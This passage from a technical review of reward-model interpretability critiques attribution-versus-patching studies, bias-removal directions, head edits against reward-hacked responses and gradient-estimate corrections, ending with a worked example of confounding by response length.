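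The near-zero effect of the last MLP is harder to explain. Swapping its final-token output for the one from the dispreferred response should lower the reward by about 5.60, apart from the change in normalization. Nadaf suggests that late MLPs have little effect because parallel paths compensate for them, but the last MLP has no later component that could compensate for it.

The more likely cause is that the library copies activations only up to the end of the shorter text. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the copy never reaches the preferred response's final token. No attention sublayer follows the last MLP, so changes at other positions can't reach the reward head, and the measured effect is exactly zero whatever the MLP contributes. The same problem would shrink the effects of the MLPs just before it, because only one or two attention sublayers remain to carry a change to the final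 token. If the dispreferred response is longer, the final token receives an activation from partway through the other text, which is also the wrong comparison. Only a pair of equal length would avoid both problems, and Nadaf doesn't report the lengths of the patched responses, so it is unclear which case applies.

The largest effect is also suspiciously large. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, Skywork's average gap between the two responses was 6.4 points. Swapping the first MLP's output changed the reward by 30.31 points, nearly five times as much. The gap for the patched pair isn't reported, and one sublayer's effect can exceed the gap if others offset it. But the swap also combines the embedding of one word with the first MLP's output for a different word, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. In that case, much of the 30-point change comes from disrupting the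 model, not from the sublayer's part in the preference.

Ignoring signs can turn a positive rank correlation between attributions and patching effects into a negative one. Suppose four components have attributions of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and patching effects of 1, 3, −3 and −1. The two methods agree on the direction of every effect, and their rank correlation is 0.6. Without the signs, the attributions are 3, 1, 1 and 3 and the effects are 1, 3, 3 and 1, so the correlation is −1. Nadaf doesn't report signed rank correlations, and they are hard to guess.

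The p-values overstate the evidence because they treat the 64 sublayers as independent observations, even though neighboring layers read nearly the same residual stream. On the helpfulness pair, attribution is concentrated in late layers and patching effects in early ones, and these opposite trends are enough to produce a negative correlation. More importantly, a p-value calculated within one pair can't show whether the correlation holds on other pairs. If each model's three pairs are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the average correlation includes zero in both models (−0.73 to 0.21 in Skywork and −0.58 to 0.52 in ArmoRM).

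Rounding may make the rankings even less reliable. Both models ran in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, in which a score between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 0.0625. If the library records scores this way, the order of the weakest sublayers is partly noise, and a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as that of the strongest. Nadaf also reports that ArmoRM's correlation on the correctness pair was 0.125 by rank but 0.42 by Pearson's measure, which uses the values themselves, so a few extreme sublayers can evidently determine the result.

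For ArmoRM, a low correlation could also mean that the attributions describe a score the model never computed, because they weight its 19 objectives equally instead of using its prompt-dependent weights.

The Skywork interval is hard to reconcile with a strong positive correlation, at least for this kind of patch, and there are good theoretical reasons not to expect one. So an analyst shouldn't use the size of a direct attribution to guess how much the reward depends on a component. This also weakens Nadaf's advice to explore with attribution and confirm with patching, because on the helpfulness pair, patching only the three components with the largest attributions would have missed all three with the largest patching effects.

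Nadaf's study doesn't show that readings fail in general, since it didn't test gradient estimates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.972 between attribution patching, which is a gradient estimate, and activation patching in one robot-control model, but in a second model the gradient gave the wrong sign for one kind of change. Nadaf suggests that the disagreement is sharper in reward models than in ordinary language models because a single output leaves more room for compensation. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't run the same comparison on an ordinary language model.

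No larger replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even at Nadaf's speed, patching 30 pairs would take only 15 hours per model on one GPU. A replication would address most of the objections above if it used pairs of equal length, patched only the final token and kept the signs.

### Concept directions and the head

In one comparison from the same study, the reading predicts the result of the intervention almost perfectly. For each of six concepts, Nadaf reports the cosine between the concept's direction and w, and the slope of the reward when the experimenter adds that direction, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream. The ratio in the table is the slope divided by the cosine.

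| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
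| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

In Skywork, multiplying the cosine by 2.9 predicts every slope to within 3 percent. This would be impressive if the directions had passed through many layers on their way to the head. If Nadaf added them at the last layer, it is close to algebra. Adding αv to the final vector h changes the reward by

w·(h + αv) − w·h = α w·v = α ‖w‖ cos(v, w)

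so the slope must equal the cosine times the length of w. Normalization rescales the result but barely disturbs the proportion when the added vector is short.

According to Nadaf's appendix, the library extracts directions at the final layer by default and adds them at "the chosen layer", but the appendix doesn't name the layer used for the published figures. The nearly constant ratio suggests it was the final layer. If the directions had passed through several layers first, each direction would probably have produced a different response, and the ratio would have varied more.

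The ratio varies in ArmoRM, from 0.046 to 0.102, probably because the head direction is averaged. The cosine still gives the right sign for all six concepts, but an analyst who assumed a constant ratio could misjudge one slope relative to another by a factor of two.

Even where the reading and the intervention match, they may not show how the model treats the concept. At the last layer, ignoring normalization, w·v is proportional to the average reward of the texts that display the concept minus that of the texts that lack it, so the cosine mostly reflects which example texts scored higher. In Skywork, confidence and hedging both have positive slopes although they are opposites, so the confident and the hedged examples must each have scored higher than their counterparts. Perhaps the examples chosen to display a concept were also better or fuller answers.

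When tested on rewritten inputs, Skywork scored sycophantic, confident and longer versions of a response lower on average than the plain versions, even though adding the directions for agreement, confidence and verbosity raised the score. Nadaf proposes that the model rewards agreement on substance and penalizes flattery. That may explain the result for agreement, but confidence and length showed the same reversal, which suggests that the directions don't isolate their concepts. With only two or three rewritten pairs per concept, the test gives reason to doubt the directions but doesn't establish that they fail.

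### Removing a bias just before the head

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used directions of this kind to correct biases in five reward models. For length, they averaged the final hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every response's final hidden state:

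h′ = h − (p·h) p

With a linear head, the reward changes by

r′ − r = −(p·h)(w·p)

Both factors are readings, so the normal run is enough to calculate the new reward of any response. We still need an experiment to learn whether removing p also removes the bias and leaves the model's other judgments intact.

Removing the length direction largely corrected the length bias. Each model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school mathematics problems, with the correct answer either concise or padded. Before the removal, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose correctly 81.2 percent of the time when the right answer was concise but only 56.2 percent when it was verbose. Afterward, the figures were 81.9 and 75.5 percent. Two of the other three recent models also improved significantly on verbose answers. The result was even clearer for expressions of uncertainty. Opening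 a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the five models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. With the uncertainty direction removed, the effect of such phrases ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain.

The same treatment worked poorly for sycophancy. The researchers built a direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggested answer from disagreeing. On one benchmark, removing it cut the rate at which Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 30.5 to 17.7 percent. But on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 35.9 to 16.0 percent. The Allen Institute's model did worse on mathematics, where it accepted more wrong suggestions than before (88.7 percent, up from 75.6) and far fewer correct ones (27.6 percent, down from 96.3). The formula for the change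 in reward holds in these cases too. The problem is that agreement with a user who is right and agreement with a user who is wrong seem to lie along much the same direction.

The strength of the removal also matters. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence ratings to answers and checked whether the models preferred high ratings on questions they got right. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 before removal to 0.39 after a full removal of the confidence directions, then fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. Each response's reward changes linearly with strength, but the model's choice changes abruptly when one response's reward overtakes another's. Finding the best strength therefore requires computing the resulting rankings, even when the attribution for each reward is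 exact.

The same study can be used to test a more common kind of observational evidence, probe accuracy. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state to predict the chosen answer's position in a multiple-choice list. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random example from one class above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a more accurate probe meant a more important direction, removing position directions should help most where the AUC is highest. The last two columns of the table show how much accuracy on mathematics questions varied with the position of the correct answer, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

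| Reward model | Probe AUC | Variation before removal | Variation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.935 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.889 | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.653 | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.642 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The DeBERTa model improved the most and had one of the two weakest probes. It also had the most bias to remove, but that can't explain why the smallest Skywork model barely improved, since it had the second-largest bias and a good probe. The comparison is inexact because the classifier and the removed directions came from different methods. Still, the results fit the warning that a network can carry information without using it.

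Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the head instead of the hidden state. They start with pairs in which a reward model wrongly prefers a "hacked" response, one that matches a good answer in length and structure but contains a planted flaw, such as a citation of false authority. For each kind of flaw k, the direction v_k is the average shift in the final hidden state from the good to the hacked response, scaled to length 1. With P as the projection onto all these directions together, the new head is

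w′ = w − αPw

At α = 1, this gives every response the same reward as removing the directions from its hidden state, because w·(h − Ph) equals (w − Pw)·h. The effect on the pairs that supplied the directions also follows without any experiment:

w′·v_k = (1 − α) w·v_k

The average lead of the hacked responses falls to zero at α = 1 and becomes negative above it. Liu and colleagues used values of α between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edit was certain to reverse the average preference on those pairs.

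The evidence for the method therefore has to come from other pairs. On held-out examples of the targeted flaws, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response rose by 15 to 36 percentage points in all eight reward models. On other kinds of flaw, the share changed by between −1.9 and 4.4 points. A direction estimated from a few pairs evidently carried over to new text with the same kind of flaw. This is an empirical result about the responses that an analyst couldn't have derived from the exact relation between w and v_k.

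### A reward model with an exact reading

In most reward models, exact readings of this kind exist only near the output. SARM, the model from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* whose head reads sparse features directly, has its head in the middle of the original network. It computes the reward as

r = Σ z_i w_i

where z_i is the strength of sparse feature i and w_i its weight in the new head. Setting feature i to zero changes the reward by exactly −z_i w_i. With no later components and no final normalization, nothing can compensate, and the effect of removing several features is the sum of their separate effects.

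The guarantee covers only edits to the features themselves. SARM keeps the strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. If a change to the text or an earlier layer weakens one feature, another may take its place, and the attribution doesn't include that replacement.

The researchers took the feature most closely tied to preferred responses on safety prompts, multiplied its weight by a constant, and compared scores before and after on a different benchmark. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores hardly moved. The formula already fixes how far a score moves for a given feature strength, so the experiment tested whether the feature was active on the intended responses and mostly inactive elsewhere, which it was. Because the experiment edited only one feature, it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands of others.

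An analyst can know exactly how many points a feature adds to a score and still be wrong about what the model is rewarding. GPT-4o described SARM's features after seeing text that activated them. It labeled one feature as concerning ethical considerations, but the examples for that feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions.

The restriction to linear features doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a conventional Skywork model with 7.5 billion scored 71.8. With a randomly initialized encoder instead of a pretrained one, SARM scored 68.4. A developer who wants exact readings can therefore build a model that provides them. This doesn't help someone studying an existing reward model, because a SARM trained on the same preferences may compute its scores differently.

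### Neurons chosen by their activation

The other evidence from inside reward models, away from the head, comes from groups of neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. They measured each neuron's average activation on the data for one objective and treated the top 10 percent as that objective's neurons. They then set all of these neurons to zero together and measured the change in accuracy.

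In models trained only on harmlessness, this cut accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In models trained only on helpfulness, it cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote the objective their model was trained on and often suppress the other.

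A simpler explanation, that the ablation weakened all of the models' judgments, fits much of the same data. Before the ablation, the harmlessness models preferred the right response in 99 percent of pairs that called for refusing an offensive request, but in only 6 percent of pairs that called for answering a harmless request that sounds dangerous. After it, the figures were 72 and 33 percent, both closer to the 50 percent that guessing would give. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that scores bunched closer to zero after the ablation. General damage would have much the same effects, and would raise accuracy on any task where the models had been reliably wrong.

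Their comparison with randomly chosen neurons doesn't rule this out. Zeroing the high-activation neurons did more harm than zeroing random ones, but zeroing a strongly active neuron is also a larger change. A neuron that is equally active on every response can't help distinguish a good response from a bad one, yet zeroing it may still disrupt later layers. Replacing each activation with its average leaves such neurons nearly unchanged. They tried this but set it aside because the results varied too much between models.

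The experiment removed the neurons as a group, so it also can't show whether a neuron with twice the average activation of another matters twice as much. It shows that the group contains neurons the model needs, which is a much weaker claim than saying each neuron's average activation agrees with the effect of removing it.

Ablating the neurons selected for only one objective had little effect on either, which made the labels themselves doubtful. In models trained on both kinds of data, ablating the neurons selected for both objectives reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating those selected only for harmlessness reduced it by 1.2 and 0.8 points, respectively, and ablating those selected only for helpfulness reduced it by 0 and 0.8.

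Neurons with high average activation in both the helpfulness and harmlessness models often had opposite effects on harmlessness tasks, depending on which model their activations came from. Tanwar and Atanasova copied these shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then separately from the harmlessness model. They scored each task +1 if both swaps moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, both averages were close to zero.

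## Gradient estimates against patching in other transformers

No published study appears to compare attribution patching with activation patching inside a reward model. Researchers have often compared them in language models, which have the same architecture up to the final layer. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures, so when the two disagree, the gradient estimate is usually wrong. Its error ranges from a few percent in good cases to the wrong sign in the worst.

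### Early tests

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared gradient estimates with patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. They scored the connections between components both ways and found a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its old value to its new one. The output changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect.

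The same estimates were still good at finding *circuits*, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. On two of three tasks, they picked out the connections in a previously published circuit more accurately than a slower automated search that used real patches. Finding a circuit only requires important connections to score higher than unimportant ones, which can happen even when an estimate is double the true effect.

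In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for important components that the gradient had ranked low. Many were the queries and keys of saturated attention heads, and recomputing the attention weights corrected many of these low rankings. Even without that fix, the gradient found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in blocks. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text. They measured how well the gradient ranked components, not how close its estimates were in size to the effects of patching.

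They also devised a check for important components missing from a shortlist. The analyst patches random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. The difference puts a statistical upper limit on the effect the shortlist could have missed. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, which would be false if components strongly compensated for one another.

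### Errors by type of component

Zhang and Wang measured the error for several kinds of component in open language models. The table gives the median error relative to the true patching effect, before and after the second-order correction described below.

| Component | Model | Gradient estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention head | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
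| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention head | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
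| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The gradient estimates the effect of patching well for attention heads but poorly for whole MLP outputs and the residual stream, where a patch changes much more of the network's state.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found a similar weakness. They took 100 sentences of the "Mary and John" kind, swapped the two names, and correlated the estimates with the effects of real patches in eight language models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had almost no correlation with those effects (0.006). Their own method reached 0.956 with the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

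RelP modifies the backward pass by treating attention weights and normalization factors as constants. It also replaces the slope of a neuron's activation function at the current point with the function's output divided by its input, which is the average slope between zero and that point. An average slope often predicts the effect of a large change better than the slope at one end.

Normalization is probably not the source of most of the gain. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 models to work with a fixed scale in place of normalization. This did not make attribution patching significantly more accurate, but it did improve direct attribution, whose error came entirely from normalization. In the original GPT-2 small, the direct attributions of attention heads differed from their direct effects, measured with normalization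 recomputed, by an average of 49 percent of the size of those effects. The figure would differ in a reward model, but an error this large is a reason not to treat the normalization term as a minor correction.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the gradient's error arises downstream of the patched component. This must be true for attention heads and the residual stream, because only the computation after them can introduce curvature. For neurons, however, their results suggest that most of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function. Patching just after that function instead of just before it cut the error in Pythia-410M from 35.2 to 4.3 percent, and the function is the only step between those two points.

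The chain rule may explain the conflict. If a neuron turns its input z into a = f(z), the curvature of the reward with respect to z is

d²r/dz² = (dr/da)·f″(z) + (d²r/da²)·f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, f″(z), multiplied by the downstream gradient. Zhang and Wang compared the total with f″(z) alone, so they could find almost no correlation even if the first term dominated.

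### The reliability score and the second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the Hessian term of the Taylor expansion. For an activation with 4,096 values, the Hessian has nearly 17 million entries, but the calculation never needs the whole matrix. The analyst first computes the gradient g of the output with respect to the activation. Multiplying g by the planned change δ gives a single number, g·δ. A second backward pass, with δ held fixed, differentiates that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, a *Hessian-vector product*, which describes how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. Multiplying by δ again gives δᵀHδ, and the corrected estimate is

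g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The *reliability score* compares the size of the correction with the size of the original estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. At a score of 0.05, the correction would change the estimate by 5 percent, and at 1 it would double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads, but its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th. The Hessian term added 0.230, so the reliability score was 0.230/0.174, or 1.32. The corrected estimate of 0.404 ranked 12th but was still only about half the true effect.

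Zhang and Wang recommend a procedure in three steps:

1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Correct only the flagged ones.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the improvement from correcting everything and took 28 percent of the compute.

In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score cutoff of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64 percent of its warnings were false. Most of the mistakes seem to involve components that have little effect. When Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter with the smallest true effects, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every model they tested. The score misses thresholds beyond the starting point, and it would be zero for component A in the three-component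 example.

Analysts care most about the components with the largest effects, and these are harder to estimate. The next table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "years" task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the "facts" task, it predicts the next word of a factual statement.

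| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
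| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on names but barely helps on facts, and curvature is unlikely to be the reason. Zhang and Wang also tried *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient at points along the path from the old activation to the new one. With enough points, that average gives the exact effect of the patch, however much the gradient varies along the path. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, ten points left an error of 40.6 percent, almost the same as the five-step correction, and the two methods also nearly matched on facts in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the patch, they may be estimating the effect of a slightly different change from the one the patch makes, though Zhang and Wang don't discuss this. If so, part of the error comes from that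 difference, and no correction for curvature can remove it.

#### When a correction costs more than a patch

A second-order correction is only worth computing if it takes less time than patching the component. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both on Gemma-2-9B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer, while their own method, which patches 256 neurons, took less than 3 seconds including the gradient. In Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 patches. They ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time, so better code might narrow the gap, but at these speeds an analyst would do better to patch a flagged component than to correct its gradient estimate.

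Zhang and Wang describe a faster route, which computes a single product for all components together and reads off each one's share. However, the share of component i is then

δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i + Σ δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j

where the sum runs over all other components j. The sum contains interactions, which play no part when component i changes alone. They can be large. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined size of a head's interaction terms with its own curvature term. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. The joint calculation therefore needs its own test against patching, separate from the test of corrections computed one component at a time.

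### Learning the error from a few patches

The method of Zhang and colleagues, Guided-AP, uses patches to learn what kind of error the gradient makes. If g_i is the gradient estimate for component i and Δ_i its true effect, the final estimate is

Δ_i, if the analyst patched component i

g_i + c, if not

where c is a correction learned from the patched components. On a single prompt, the analyst first patches a pilot sample of 64 components, drawn evenly from eight groups ranked by the size of their gradient estimates. The correction c is the median of the errors Δ_i − g_i in that sample. If five errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median would be 0.02, and an unpatched component with an estimate of 0.10 would get 0.12. The remaining 192 patches go to the components with the largest estimates.

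A single shift helps only if the errors tend to have the same sign, which they often do. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in 43 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the task. Compared with using the same computing time to patch only the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17 percent on names, 26 percent on facts and 20 percent on subject-verb agreement. In two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reductions ranged from 11 to 24 percent.

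The plain gradient estimate was already good. In a subset of the Gemma prompts, its total error was between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the total effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7 and 1.2 percent. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters mainly to someone who needs accurate sizes for thousands of small effects.

Rounding probably accounts for some of the shared error. Every patching effect is a patched score minus the same unpatched score, so a rounding error in the unpatched score shifts all the effects by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final scores at higher precision, the gains in Gemma fell to between 10 and 23 percent. Reward models that run in bfloat16 are far more susceptible, because their rounding error may exceed the true effect of most neurons.

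The choice of pilot sample is crucial. When Zhang and colleagues learned the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on names in Gemma. Components with large effects have untypical errors, so a researcher who patches only a shortlist learns little about the accuracy of the estimates outside it.

#### Errors that recur across prompts

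Many questions concern a component's average effect over a set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the error in a component's gradient estimate on one prompt often resembles its error on other prompts for the same task. They made 1,600 patches of attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged each head's errors, and added that average to the head's gradient estimate on 100 new prompts. On prompts about facts, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75 percent in one model and 79 percent in another, without any patches on the new prompts.

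Averaging the 1,600 measured effects without the gradient would have given 6 to 15 times as much error. A head's true effect varies from prompt to prompt, and the gradient captures much of that variation, so the patches are needed only to correct the gradient's errors.

The correction can also make estimates worse. On names in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 percent. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.3, a correction of 0.5 reduces the error, but one of 0.7 or −0.1 increases it. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they patched heads on the prompts where their gradient estimates were largest, and the errors there may not have been typical. On subject-verb agreement, the correction had no clear effect in either model.

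Learning the errors also uses computation that could go to extra patches. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues calculated that an analysis would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts before the correction worked better than those extra patches.

### Recovering circuits

More accurate estimates don't necessarily lead to a better circuit. Zhang and Wang compared the five highest-ranked heads on the years task in GPT-2 small with the five that had the largest true effects. The overlap rose from 70 percent with the plain gradient to 83 percent with the five-step correction. For the top 20 heads, it rose only from 49 to 54 percent. On the name task, the overlap for the top 20 was 95 percent with the plain gradient and 100 percent with a single correction. Across whole rankings, the correction made almost no difference.

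The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests gradient estimates without matching them to a list of components. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, disables the rest, and measures how closely the reduced model reproduces the full model's behavior at a range of sizes. A score of 0 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the plain gradient scored 0.086 and the five-step correction 0.027. The five-step correction beat both the plain gradient and a version of integrated gradients in five of six settings. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where the plain gradient did best, at 0.045 against 0.054. The benchmark disables many connections at once, so interactions between them also affect the score.

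### Two robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* shows how differently gradient estimates can perform in two models built for the same purpose. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and patched the output of the attention sublayers in the part of each model that generates the movements.

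The correlation between gradient estimates and patching effects was 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst disagreements came from changes of direction in the instruction. At four layers of π0.5, the gradient estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the patching effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding those changes raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so the disagreement was not confined to that kind of instruction.

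The researchers suggest that nonlinear effects build up over many layers, since the gradient was least accurate in early ones. Depth alone can't explain the failure, because GR00T's movement module has 32 layers and the gradient worked well there. The output measure may have contributed. Both tests used the squared error between the predicted and recorded movement. Near the minimum of a squared error, the gradient is close to zero and curvature determines almost the whole effect. The altered instructions affected π0.5 less than GR00T, so π0.5 may have stayed closer to that minimum, though the study doesn't test this explanation. Syed and colleagues had already warned that attribution patching fails completely when the output measure is exactly at its minimum.

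### What may carry over to reward models

A reward score doesn't have that particular problem, because it is the model's direct output and not a distance from a target. The linear head should also help a little. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 33.3 percent for the raw score of the correct word, which is similar to a reward, and 40.9 percent for its log-probability, which passes the scores through another curved function. The closest match to a reward model in their study is Llama-3.1-8B, the language model on which Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is built, but training on preferences may have changed how the reward model's later layers respond to a patch.

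The size of the patch is a greater concern, because the two responses in a preference pair differ far more than two sentences with one name swapped. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the gradient estimate's median error was 7.4 percent when Zhang and Wang replaced a single token, 16.1 percent when they took the activation from another prompt, and 18.3 percent when they set the activation to zero. A second-order correction reduced the last two errors to 3.5 and 3.8 percent. It also cut errors by more than half when they swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. These results suggest that gradient estimates will be less accurate for response pairs but still useful, at least for single heads. However, all the prompts were far shorter than a typical chatbot response.

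Making the two responses more alike would shrink the patch, but a small edit often can't turn a bad response into a good one. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a study of how models judge whether a document answers a query. Changing a few words is rarely enough to make a relevant document irrelevant. A small edit can change a narrow property, such as whether a response opens with hedging or confidence, and gradient estimates should be most accurate for pairs that differ in this way.

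Agreement between the gradient estimate and the patching result is weaker evidence when the two responses have different lengths. Both calculations use the same mismatched positions, so their results may match closely even if the swap is meaningless.

The evidence is also a reason not to use the gradient for the comparison that Nadaf made. The gradient is least accurate for whole sublayers, and there are only 64 of them, so efficient code can patch them all quickly. Zhang and colleagues patched all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B in about one to two minutes, though on short prompts. The gradient is more useful for the thousands of attention heads and neurons inside the sublayers, where its errors are smaller and patching every component on long responses would still be slow.

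## Associations across responses, confounding and balance

Confounders can distort an association between a feature and the reward across many responses, but not a gradient estimate, because the estimate describes a single run of the model.

### A feature that goes with length

Suppose an analyst scores 200 responses. A feature is active in 100 of them, 80 of which are long, and inactive in the other 100, 20 of which are long. Being long adds 2 points to the reward. The feature adds 0.5 points when active, and switching it off would remove them. Nothing else affects the reward.

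| | Long responses | Short responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 80, scoring 2.5 | 20, scoring 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Feature inactive | 20, scoring 2.0 | 80, scoring 0 | 0.4 |

The raw difference is 1.7, more than three times the feature's effect. Length accounts for the rest:

raw difference = 0.5 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.7

Among long responses alone the difference is 0.5, and among short ones it is also 0.5. To describe how unlike the two groups are, analysts usually divide the difference in a covariate by its standard deviation within the groups. For length this gives

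(0.8 − 0.2) / √( (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 2 ) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

A common rule of thumb accepts values up to about 0.1.

Matching restores balance. If the analyst pairs each response that has the feature with one of the same length that lacks it, and uses no response twice, the result is 20 long pairs and 20 short ones. Half of each matched group is long, so the imbalance is zero, and the difference in reward is 0.5. But matching discards 60 of the 100 responses with the feature, which may change the estimand. If the feature added 0.6 to long responses and 0.1 to short ones, its average effect where it is active would be 0.5, but the matched pairs would give 0.35 because only half of them are long.

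Weighting keeps all 100 responses without the feature. The analyst counts each long one four times and each short one a quarter of a time, which makes that group 80 percent long as well. Its average reward rises to 1.6, and the difference is again 0.5. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the 20 long responses carry most of the weight. The weighted group is only as informative as about 31 equally weighted responses (100² divided by 325, the sum of the squared weights).

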